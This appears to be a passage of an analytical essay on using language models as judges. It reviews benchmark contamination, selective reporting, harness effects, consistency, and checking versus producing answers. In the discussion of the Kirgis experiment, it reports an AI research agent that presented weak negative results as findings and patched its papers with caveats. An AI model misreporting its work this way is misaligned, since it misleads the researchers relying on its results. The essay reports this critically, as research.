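None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests or the five in Krakauer's core battery requires a model to grade anything. Among the 19 subtasks in Kearns' thesis, the closest to grading is probably one on formal fallacies, in which the model decides whether an argument is valid. It had a moderate loading on the factor for reasoning and semantic intuition. This is mildly encouraging, but checking one self-contained argument is a small part of what judges do. When language models mark a benchmark, their marking affects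 the scores in the data but is not itself scored.

Whether judging should load on the general factor depends on why the factor exists. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical regularity in test scores from a single capacity that causes it. If there is such a capacity and judging draws on it, a high loading would be no surprise. But in 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor can also appear without one. If each test draws on a large sample of small, separate skills, any two tests will share some of those skills and will correlate for that reason alone. On this view, judging would correlate with the other tests only to the extent that it uses the same skills. It might share subject knowledge with them, but not the habit of applying a rubric evenly to a hundred answers in a row.

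To test properly whether judging is partly a separate ability, a few hundred models would need to grade the same answers, with verdicts known in advance, as in Zhu's experiment with science checklists. The study would need several judging tests on different subjects, because a single test couldn't distinguish an ability to judge from a quirk of that test. If the judging tests correlated with each other more strongly than their loadings on the general factor predict, judging would be partly a separate ability, as Ilić and Gignac found for reading and knowledge. The analysis should also adjust for model size. A plain correlation between overall scores and grading accuracy would be a useful start, but it couldn't show whether judging is partly separate from general ability.

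Even a high loading on the general factor would be of limited help in choosing an evaluator, because the choice is usually among the best few models, which are close together on that factor. Suppose judging had a loading of 0.81, so that the factor accounted for 66% of the variance in grading accuracy across all models. If these top models were only half as spread out on the factor, and the part of their grading accuracy it doesn't explain varied as much as it does across all models, the factor would account for about 32% of the variance among them. With a loading of 0.64, it would account for about 15%.

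## Why scores on many tasks can mislead

The general factor comes from benchmark scores, so anything that distorts the scores can distort the estimate of ability. The usual defence is to use many tests. Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that several flawed tests of mathematics should together give a better estimate than any one of them, because their errors tend to cancel. This works for independent errors, such as a few wrong entries in one answer key, but not for errors that push many scores in the same direction, as leaked test questions probably do.

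### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model trains on a benchmark's questions. It can then score well by recalling answers, and its score no longer predicts how it will do on new questions. Developers try to prevent this by searching the training text for passages that match the test almost word for word, but these searches miss reworded questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how often reworded test questions appear in training data (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. A program found the training items closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged which of these were duplicates. Every question in MBPP, a set of short programming problems,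 had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test built around short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, whose questions were not in this training in any form. On TrueDetective, a related test, accuracy stayed flat. The model had apparently learned to do MuSR questions without getting better at reasoning in general. In a further experiment, duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimate for real training data, and accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

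These results may not carry over to the largest models, since Olmo 3 is small. It also started out barely above chance on TrueDetective, so the test may have been too hard to show a gain. The search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions, so the experiment used artificial ones.

Leading models also show evidence of contamination. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, and developers long used it to advertise their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "increasingly contaminated". Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix for some of the tasks. The company also audited tasks that models often failed, about a quarter of the benchmark, and found that at least 59% of them had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. Scores on the benchmark therefore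 partly reflect earlier exposure to the fixes and errors in the checks, as well as skill at fixing bugs.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that gain is surely real progress, but the scores alone can't show how much.

A common reply is that memorisation would produce a different pattern of errors. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared models and people on 160 problems in *abductive reasoning*, which means finding the best explanation for some facts. The problems that most models got wrong were usually hard for people too (r = 0.67). People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 85% of the time on problems that at least three quarters solved. Models that had memorised the answers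 should have done well on the hard problems too. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation of that test, but weaker evidence against the effect that Spiesberger and colleagues found, because training on near-copies could raise scores on every problem and still leave the hard ones hardest.

Contamination matters most when the chosen judge will grade new work. A judge might do well in a trial on old benchmark questions because the answers were in its training data, and then do worse on new questions.

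### Selected successes

A demonstration can be genuine and still mislead people who don't know how many other attempts failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, raise this problem about AI-written papers that developers submit to conferences. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 20% chance, ten submissions would produce at least one acceptance 89% of the time. Conference reviewing is also partly random. When NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results showed that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

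*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) makes a similar complaint about scientific discoveries credited to language models. It argues that readers need to see every attempt and the full conversation between the researcher and the model, and to have some idea of what the same researcher could have done without the model. Few announcements of such discoveries include any of this information.

Selection affects leaderboards too. Kearns cites Singh and colleagues, who found that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Choosing which scores to publish introduces a bias even if every score is measured honestly. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. If the company publishes only the highest rating, that rating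 will be about 15 points too high on average.

One success proves that a model can do something, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will do it, which anyone using the model as a judge needs to know. Researchers can address this by choosing the tasks in advance and reporting every result, as Kirgis and colleagues did in their own experiment.

### Wording and set-up

A model's answers can also change when a question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Kearns' thesis cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically.

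People are also sensitive to wording, on some questions more so than models. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares nine models with people on survey questions. When the wording of questions about values changed but the meaning didn't, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and the other eight 100%. Results for option order were more mixed. Reversing the options on a question about attention to politics moved people's answers by 4.4 points and Mistral's by 10.6, while three other models' answers barely moved. Giving a consistent opinion is different from giving a correct answer, but these results suggest that sensitivity to wording varies a lot between models and has to be tested for each one.

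A test's set-up can affect scores far more than its wording. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other, OpenAI's adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

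| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other, and the second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first. In the standard harness, the score also depended heavily on how much the model reasoned, and the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered.

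ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, now publishes both kinds of result. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is better for comparing models. The adapter result better shows what a user could get out of Astra with OpenAI's own tools. Someone who saw only the standard result would have greatly underestimated Astra, which, with the adapter, used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

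A model's verdicts also depend on its set-up, which includes the prompt, the amount of reasoning allowed and the memory the software provides. Poor verdicts may therefore come from the set-up rather than the model. Good verdicts in a trial are evidence for the set-up tested, so switching to a cheaper one requires a new trial.

### Tests and their names

A benchmark is usually named after an ability, such as reasoning, but its questions cover only some of what people mean by the word. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Fewer than one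 in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are a little rough, since reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 after correction for chance) on the 46 papers that two of them read.

One example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. Contestants can't use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well a model will do when the numbers are large.

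Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They are more doubtful of it as a test of logical reasoning, because doing well also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the score doesn't separate these skills. Most benchmarks probably need the same scrutiny.

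Wrong answer keys are a simpler problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A flawless physicist would score about 84% on those 99 questions, because a judge that followed the key would mark the physicist wrong on the 16. The sample isn't representative of the whole exam, because it includes only questions that have exact answers and need several steps of reasoning. Errors like these may have little effect on rankings, since they lower all strong models' scores by roughly the same amount. They do more harm to claims about how able the best models are, because they make those models look worse than they are.

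### Exams made for people

Many benchmarks reuse exams that people take, and a pass means something in people because of what tends to go with it. A student who can define a haiku correctly can nearly always recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out the assumption behind this formally. They represent a way of understanding a concept as a function f, which labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct function is f\*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so an examiner can choose a small set of questions, which they call a keystone, such that

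if a person's f agrees with f\* on the keystone, then f = f\* everywhere.

This holds only for the functions that people have. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it may agree with f\* on every keystone question and still differ from it on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

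"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model was then asked to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones for the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed at writing and editing about 40% of the time. They misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing at random.

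Classification is close to what a judge does, since the model has to say whether a piece of work meets a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. The answers conflicted with the original intention about 11% of the time on average, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, gave right or deliberately wrong answers to them, and graded those answers. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. A mismatch could come from an error in writing or in grading, but either is worrying in a model that had answered the original question correctly.

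The study's main weakness is that no people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but students also recite definitions they can't apply, and it would be useful to know how often. The models are also old by now, and the two OpenAI "reasoning" models, the newest type tested, did very well at recognising their own examples, though not at the harder grading test. Even so, an exam result supports wider conclusions about a model only if the skills that go together in people also go together in models.

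### Consistency on easy tasks

More recent evidence on which skills go together comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which collects easy tasks that models sometimes get wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and most accurate on visual ones, while models showed the reverse order. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64.

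This seems to conflict with the study of abductive reasoning, in which people and models found the same problems hard. The results probably differ because that study compared problems of a single kind, while the other compared problems of different kinds. A model's difficulties with verbal puzzles may resemble a person's, but its skill at them is a weaker guide to whether it can read a chart.

The main purpose of Humanity's First Exam is to measure consistency. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The stricter score is the probability of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For a question that a model answered correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those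 tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. One wrong answer in six lowers this from 1 to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it failed only sometimes. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer would help with many of the occasional failures but not with the consistent ones. The question a model failed was usually just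 one of the four in its family, and often the same one for different companies' models. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Asking a second model may therefore not help either.

Several facts limit what we can conclude from the 86%. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that earlier models had failed, so everyday questions should be easier for models. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, fewer than the best models did, and nobody measured how consistent people are. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only question families.

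Text-only judges may also be unreliable. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, an obvious way to make a judge cheaper, its consistency score on mathematical and algorithmic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. In 8% of wrong answers, models had answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail. A judge that made this mistake would mark down an answer that correctly accounted for the change.

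The exam also relied on a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared each answer with a reference. When Claude Fable 5.2 checked a sample of the answers that Gemini had marked wrong, it flagged only about 3% as possibly right. This suggests that few of Gemini's rejections were mistaken. The check didn't cover answers that Gemini had accepted, so it doesn't measure how many of those were wrong.

### Why a grader's worst cases matter more

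When a model is used to find a solution, it can often fail many times and still be useful. If it solves a problem on 5% of tries and a reliable check picks out correct solutions, 100 independent tries will yield at least one more than 99% of the time. The user keeps a correct solution and discards the rest, so the model's best attempt determines the result.

A grader's bad verdicts stay in the results because nobody knows which ones they are. Suppose a grader marks each submission against a 20-item rubric and is right on 98% of items. If its errors are independent, it will mark every item correctly on only about 67% of submissions. If a pass requires all 20 items, one mistake is enough to fail a perfect submission. Being able to grade an exceptionally difficult answer well doesn't make up for that mistake.

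How much an evaluator's errors matter depends on how it is used. When it averages thousands of verdicts to compare two systems, a few random errors have little effect, but errors that cluster on one kind of answer can distort the result. If the evaluator regularly misreads charts, a system that puts charts in its reports will keep losing marks, and collecting more reports will not correct this.

### Proofs of open problems

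The strongest reply to these doubts comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Kelly and colleagues also mention formally verified progress, made with help from OpenAI's models, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

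A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, though it may have used known methods, as human mathematicians do. There is no answer key that could be wrong, and the checker rejects an argument with a gap, however convincing it is. The proof is correct regardless of how many attempts failed. There doesn't seem to be a good explanation of how recall could produce such a result, which counts against the view that high scores are mostly recall.

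It is less clear what the proofs show about ability outside mathematics. A model can keep trying until a proof checker accepts its answer, so even a model that is often wrong can produce a proof known to be correct. Most work that people want graded has no such checker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks with easily verified results, but see "a growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks.

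Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three worked on. It took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so that no answer could be in the training data or on the web. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and extra computing power to answer each question. The original authors then graded its papers as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and stopped with more than half its credits unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

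Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own views on how to answer the question. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes similar difficulties in other tests from 2026, including one in which agents matched published results on only a minority of tasks from *Nature* and its sister journals. So there is probably a real gap between performance on checkable and open-ended work. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because that would require giving successive models the same open-ended test, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

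Grading an essay or a research proposal is open-ended work, so the gap is a reason to doubt that a model's success in mathematics will carry over to judging. But the models in the experiment may have been better at criticising the papers than at writing them. The agent sent its work to AI reviewers dozens of times, and its own reviewer never accepted a draft. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. However, a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right to reject these two.

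## When checking an answer is easier than producing one

The AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues noticed faults in papers that the agent couldn't put right, so a model can apparently judge some work better than it can do it. Premise 2 concerns the opposite direction. Discussions of it tend to run together three claims:

- Judging needs the skill of doing, so someone who can't do a task can't judge attempts at it.
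- Doing brings the skill of judging, so someone who can do a task can also judge attempts at it. This is premise 2.
- Judging is easier than doing.

If judging requires the skill of doing, evaluators should rule out weak models as judges. If judging is easier than doing, a weak, cheap model might be good enough. Anyone who believes both needs to explain how they are compatible. Premise 2 also doesn't follow from judging being easier. Boiling an egg is easier than flying an airliner, but some pilots don't know how to boil an egg. The inference works only if the easier task requires nothing beyond the skills that the harder one requires.

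### Short checks

A person can check a finished 9×9 sudoku by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the grid matches the printed clues. Someone who has never managed to solve a sudoku can do this in a few minutes, so checking one is easier than solving it and doesn't require the same skill. Anyone who can solve a sudoku knows the rules and can presumably check one too.

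Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, makes the difference between checking and solving precise. Checking the rows, columns and boxes of a completed 9×9 Sudoku grid means looking at 243 entries, and a 100×100 grid requires only 30,000. But a 9×9 grid with 50 empty cells can be filled in 9⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways. Good programs skip nearly all of these and solve a newspaper puzzle in an instant. For larger grids, however, the work required by every known general method eventually grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

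P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of their size, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that checking generalized sudoku is in P, while solving it is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call finding a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems. Nobody has proved this for generalized sudoku, because whether P equals NP is still an open question, but most computer scientists expect that solving it is harder than checking it.

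How much of this applies to language model judges depends on what they are asked. Suppose someone proposes a delivery route through 200 towns. Adding up the distances is a quick way to check whether it is under 5,000 km. There is no known quick way to check that it is the shortest route, because that is a claim about all the other routes. Judges are often asked for this harder kind of verdict, such as whether a summary contains everything important. The theory also describes what a perfect checking procedure requires, so it can't predict whether a particular language model will follow the procedure correctly. And it needs an exact definition of a right answer, which most essays and business plans don't have.

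*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good checker: it reliably accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, using it takes far less work than producing an answer, and nobody can systematically get wrong answers past it by trying. By this standard, good checkers exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Human raters and model judges fail the last condition once someone tries hard enough to exploit them. "Only" may be slightly too strong, since anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting a day, but that check is too slow for a grader who needs marks immediately.

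### Long proofs

How hard a long proof is to check depends on how its author wrote it. If it is written in Lean, a program can check it. That program couldn't have found the proof, so checking a proof doesn't require the ability to produce it. A person still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one.

A proof in ordinary prose leaves out steps that the author expects readers to fill in. Filling a gap can be a small piece of research, so readers need some of the skill required to find a proof. Checking the proof is still usually easier than finding it, because the author has already chosen the approach. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, cite theoretical work suggesting that even neural networks with few layers can often do this sort of checking, while planning a long solution is computationally harder.

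Errors also add up over the steps of a proof, as they do over the items of a rubric. If a checker wrongly objects to just 0.1% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it would pass a correct 500-step proof only about 61% of the time. A mathematician who can find such proofs might well lack the patience to check them this carefully.

### The generation-verification gap

If a model can check better than it can solve, it should be able to improve its own results by producing many answers and keeping only those it approves. Song and colleagues call the improvement the generation-verification gap and define it as

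gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that produces answers, g is the judge, and J is the average score. The expression in square brackets weights each of f's answers according to g's verdicts, û_g. In the simplest case, answers that pass have equal weight and the rest have none. A model that filters its own answers is both f and g.

For a single question, let p be the share of tries on which the model is right, T its true acceptance rate (the share of right answers it passes) and F its false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it passes). Then

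accuracy of the passed answers = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and, when checking its answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so filtering raises the share of right answers from 60% to 82%. If it instead accepts 90% of both, it keeps 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, and the share stays at 60%.

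| True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy of passed answers | Gap | Grading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 22 points | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 0 | 58% |
| 30% | 10% | 82% | 22 points | 54% |

The judges in the top and bottom rows have the same gap, even though the bottom one rejects 70% of right answers, because for a given p the gap depends only on the ratio of T to F. Either judge may suit a developer who wants a clean set of right answers and can discard many of them, but the bottom one would not suit a student whose correct work is being marked. So a large gap shows that a judge's approval is informative, but not that the judge grades accurately.

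The gap also depends on how much room a model has to improve. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the distance to a perfect score. In the example, the gain is 22 of a possible 40 points, so the relative gap is about 55%.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives a similar result for judges that score answers instead of passing or failing them. If the judge's scores correlate at ρ with true quality, picking the highest-scoring of many candidates achieves, on average, a share ρ of the gain that a perfect judge would achieve. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the share was 50.2%. The result assumes that nobody has tailored the candidates to score well with the judge.

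Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers to each question. These are old models without the training that turns a model into an assistant, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. On school mathematics, almost no method of filtering answers helped the smallest models, although they solved some of the problems. With some methods of checking, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute. With a fixed judge, the gap shrank as the models producing the answers became more capable, apparently because the remaining errors were harder to detect.

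The sudoku results are the most surprising. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4×4 grid, which has only 12 rows, columns and boxes to check, and gave the models explicit guidelines for checking them. Only the largest models gained much from filtering out the answers they judged wrong. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of puzzles on average, and filtering raised this to 26%, so about three quarters of the grids it accepted were still wrong. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen plenty of mathematics being checked in training, but not sudoku. A model that sometimes solves a puzzle can still be unable to check a solution, even when the check is short and simple in theory.

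### Recognising and recalling facts

Judging whether Canberra is the capital of Australia takes roughly the same knowledge as naming the capital. But recognising a name is often easier than recalling it, and a model that only has to answer yes or no has fewer ways to go wrong than one that has to produce the name.

Song and colleagues found almost no gap between models' ability to check factual answers and their ability to produce them. On 3,610 trivia questions, filtering answers through these checks raised accuracy by less than a point for every model. Their explanation is that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking adds no information.

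Davidson and colleagues reached a different conclusion by controlling what the models had learned. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained models from four open families, at two sizes each, on these sentences, then tested whether each model could state the fact, accept it and reject a false version. They use "gap" for the difference between how well a model checks facts and how well it states them, which is different from the gain from filtering.

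Davidson and colleagues trained language models on invented facts, and the models learned to check the facts before they could state them. This gap usually closed with enough training, though in one small model it never did. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern when asked about real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it rejected its own wrong answers equally well, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. It would probably reject fewer of them, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores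 in this test, and a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible.

This may also explain part of the disagreement with Song and colleagues, whose models had to check their own answers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those models had seen the trivia often enough for both abilities to level off. That explanation fits somewhat poorly with Qwen-2 72B answering only 41% of the questions correctly, although the model could have learned some facts thoroughly and others not at all. Either way, a judge's false acceptance rate depends on where the wrong answers come from, and another model with similar training may make mistakes that the judge is as likely to accept as its own.

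The most direct evidence against premise 2 comes from an experiment by Davidson and colleagues, who replaced the answer in every training sentence and trained the models further. The models then correctly gave the new answer when asked, but when checking answers, they also accepted the old one. The training sentences omitted the fact that the old answer was now wrong, as news reports often do. A judge in this state might correctly name a company's new chief executive but still accept an answer that names the previous one.

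Commercial models show a milder version of this. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were asked whether a song held a certain place in the American charts in a given week, they were worse at rejecting the song that held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random top-ten song. More reasoning didn't reliably help on factual questions, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

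### Judging items and listing them

Many questions have more than one acceptable answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judge single answers with how well they list all the acceptable ones. Each of 240 items had 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task, the model had to decide word by word whether the rule applied. In the other, it had to list every word that satisfied the rule. The score, F1, is 1 for a perfect result and falls when a model includes wrong words or misses right ones.

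| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Without reasoning, judging was easier than listing for every model. The smaller Qwen models evidently interpreted the rules correctly, because when Chen and colleagues asked them to write each rule as a line of code, the code scored between 0.98 and 1.00, higher than the models' own judging. Reasoning closed the gap between judging and listing for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Opus, probably because it let them go through the words one at a time.

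Chen and colleagues then tried a more practical task using 164 programming problems. Instead of a list, the models had to write a set of tests that would accept every correct program and reject every wrong one. The Qwen models judged individual programs well, with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90, but the tests they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Most of the faulty tests ran without trouble but expected the wrong output. Reasoning reduced the gap for Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1. One remedy is to discard any set of tests that rejects a program already known to be correct. This cut wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but it left only 5% to 39% of the sets.

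The difference between checking and producing matters because evaluators also use models to write answer keys, rubrics and tests. A model could judge answers well and still write a key that omits acceptable ones. Having another model review the key may not help much. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in word lists, models' detection rate exceeded their false-alarm rate by 30 points for words that didn't belong, but by only 9 points for missing words. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to produce the missing item.

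### Essays

Judging an essay involves all of these kinds of checking. The judge can count the words quickly, but also has to check facts such as dates and follow the argument as one would follow a proof. To decide whether the writer has ignored the strongest objection, the judge has to think of that objection, which is also part of writing a good essay on the subject.

There is no short procedure for checking overall quality, but judging it can be easier than achieving it. Davidson and colleagues treat this as a separate, "aesthetic" kind of gap, noting that people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to reproduce it. They also cite evidence that language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own. However, ranking two decent essays correctly is harder than spotting a large difference in quality. A fine novelist may dismiss any style but her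 own, so writing well doesn't guarantee either skill.

### People who judge what they can't do

Psychology offers some support for the view that judging a task requires the skill to do it. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that the skills needed to do something well are often the same ones needed to recognise when it has been done well. In their example, the knowledge that lets someone write a grammatical sentence also lets them recognise one.

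One study tested whether people who are better at a skill are also better at judging others' work. It gave 84 students a 20-question grammar test, then invited the top and bottom quarters back to grade five other students' tests. The top group's grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, against 0.37 for the bottom group. On average, the top group misjudged each test by about 1.8 questions and the bottom group by 3.5. In another study, a short logic lesson improved weak students' ability to tell which of their own answers were right, from 3.5 out of 10 without the lesson to 9.3 with it. This suggests that learning a skill improves people's judgment of it.

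The paper's best-known finding is that weak performers greatly overestimate themselves, an effect that University of Michigan LSA's *Why we think we know more than we do* calls "still-debated". The results on grading other people don't depend on that effect, but they come from only 36 students. The task also favoured the hypothesis, because grading a multiple-choice test without an answer key is largely the same as taking it. Even so, the top group's correlation was only 0.66, so being good at grammar didn't make these students excellent graders.

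Kruger and Dunning accept that their argument doesn't apply everywhere. Basketball coaches may understand the game better than most players without being able to dunk, and an art appraiser can value fine calligraphy without the steady hand to produce it.

In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), the sociologist Harry Collins describes how people who spend time among practitioners of a skill can learn to discuss it expertly without being able to practise it. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and fellow sociologist Robert Evans argue that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. They think peer review would be impossible without it.

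Their main example is Collins himself, who spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves. He couldn't have built a detector, but he found a real weakness in an argument about one. In 2000, he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building four-kilometre detectors. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required noise level, so the large detectors needed only their extra length. Drawing on the views of a dissenting LIGO scientist, Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration the large detectors would need. It hadn't, and Barish conceded that this could add noise, though he considered it a lesser, "technical" kind.

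Later, Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a version of Turing's test. The rules banned mathematical questions, and the organisers removed obvious signs of style from the answers. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, objects that mathematics is central to the work. The reviewer would rather have a technical paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass this test.

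The objection seems right about refereeing, since the mistake in a paper may well be in the mathematics. Holding one's own in conversation is also a different task from finding errors in a manuscript. But Collins' exchange with Barish and the example of coaches show that judging doesn't always require the skill of doing. Like coaches, Kruger and Dunning's good graders know the subject. That knowledge is nearly all a person needs to do the task itself in grammar, but not in basketball.

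### From human examiners to models

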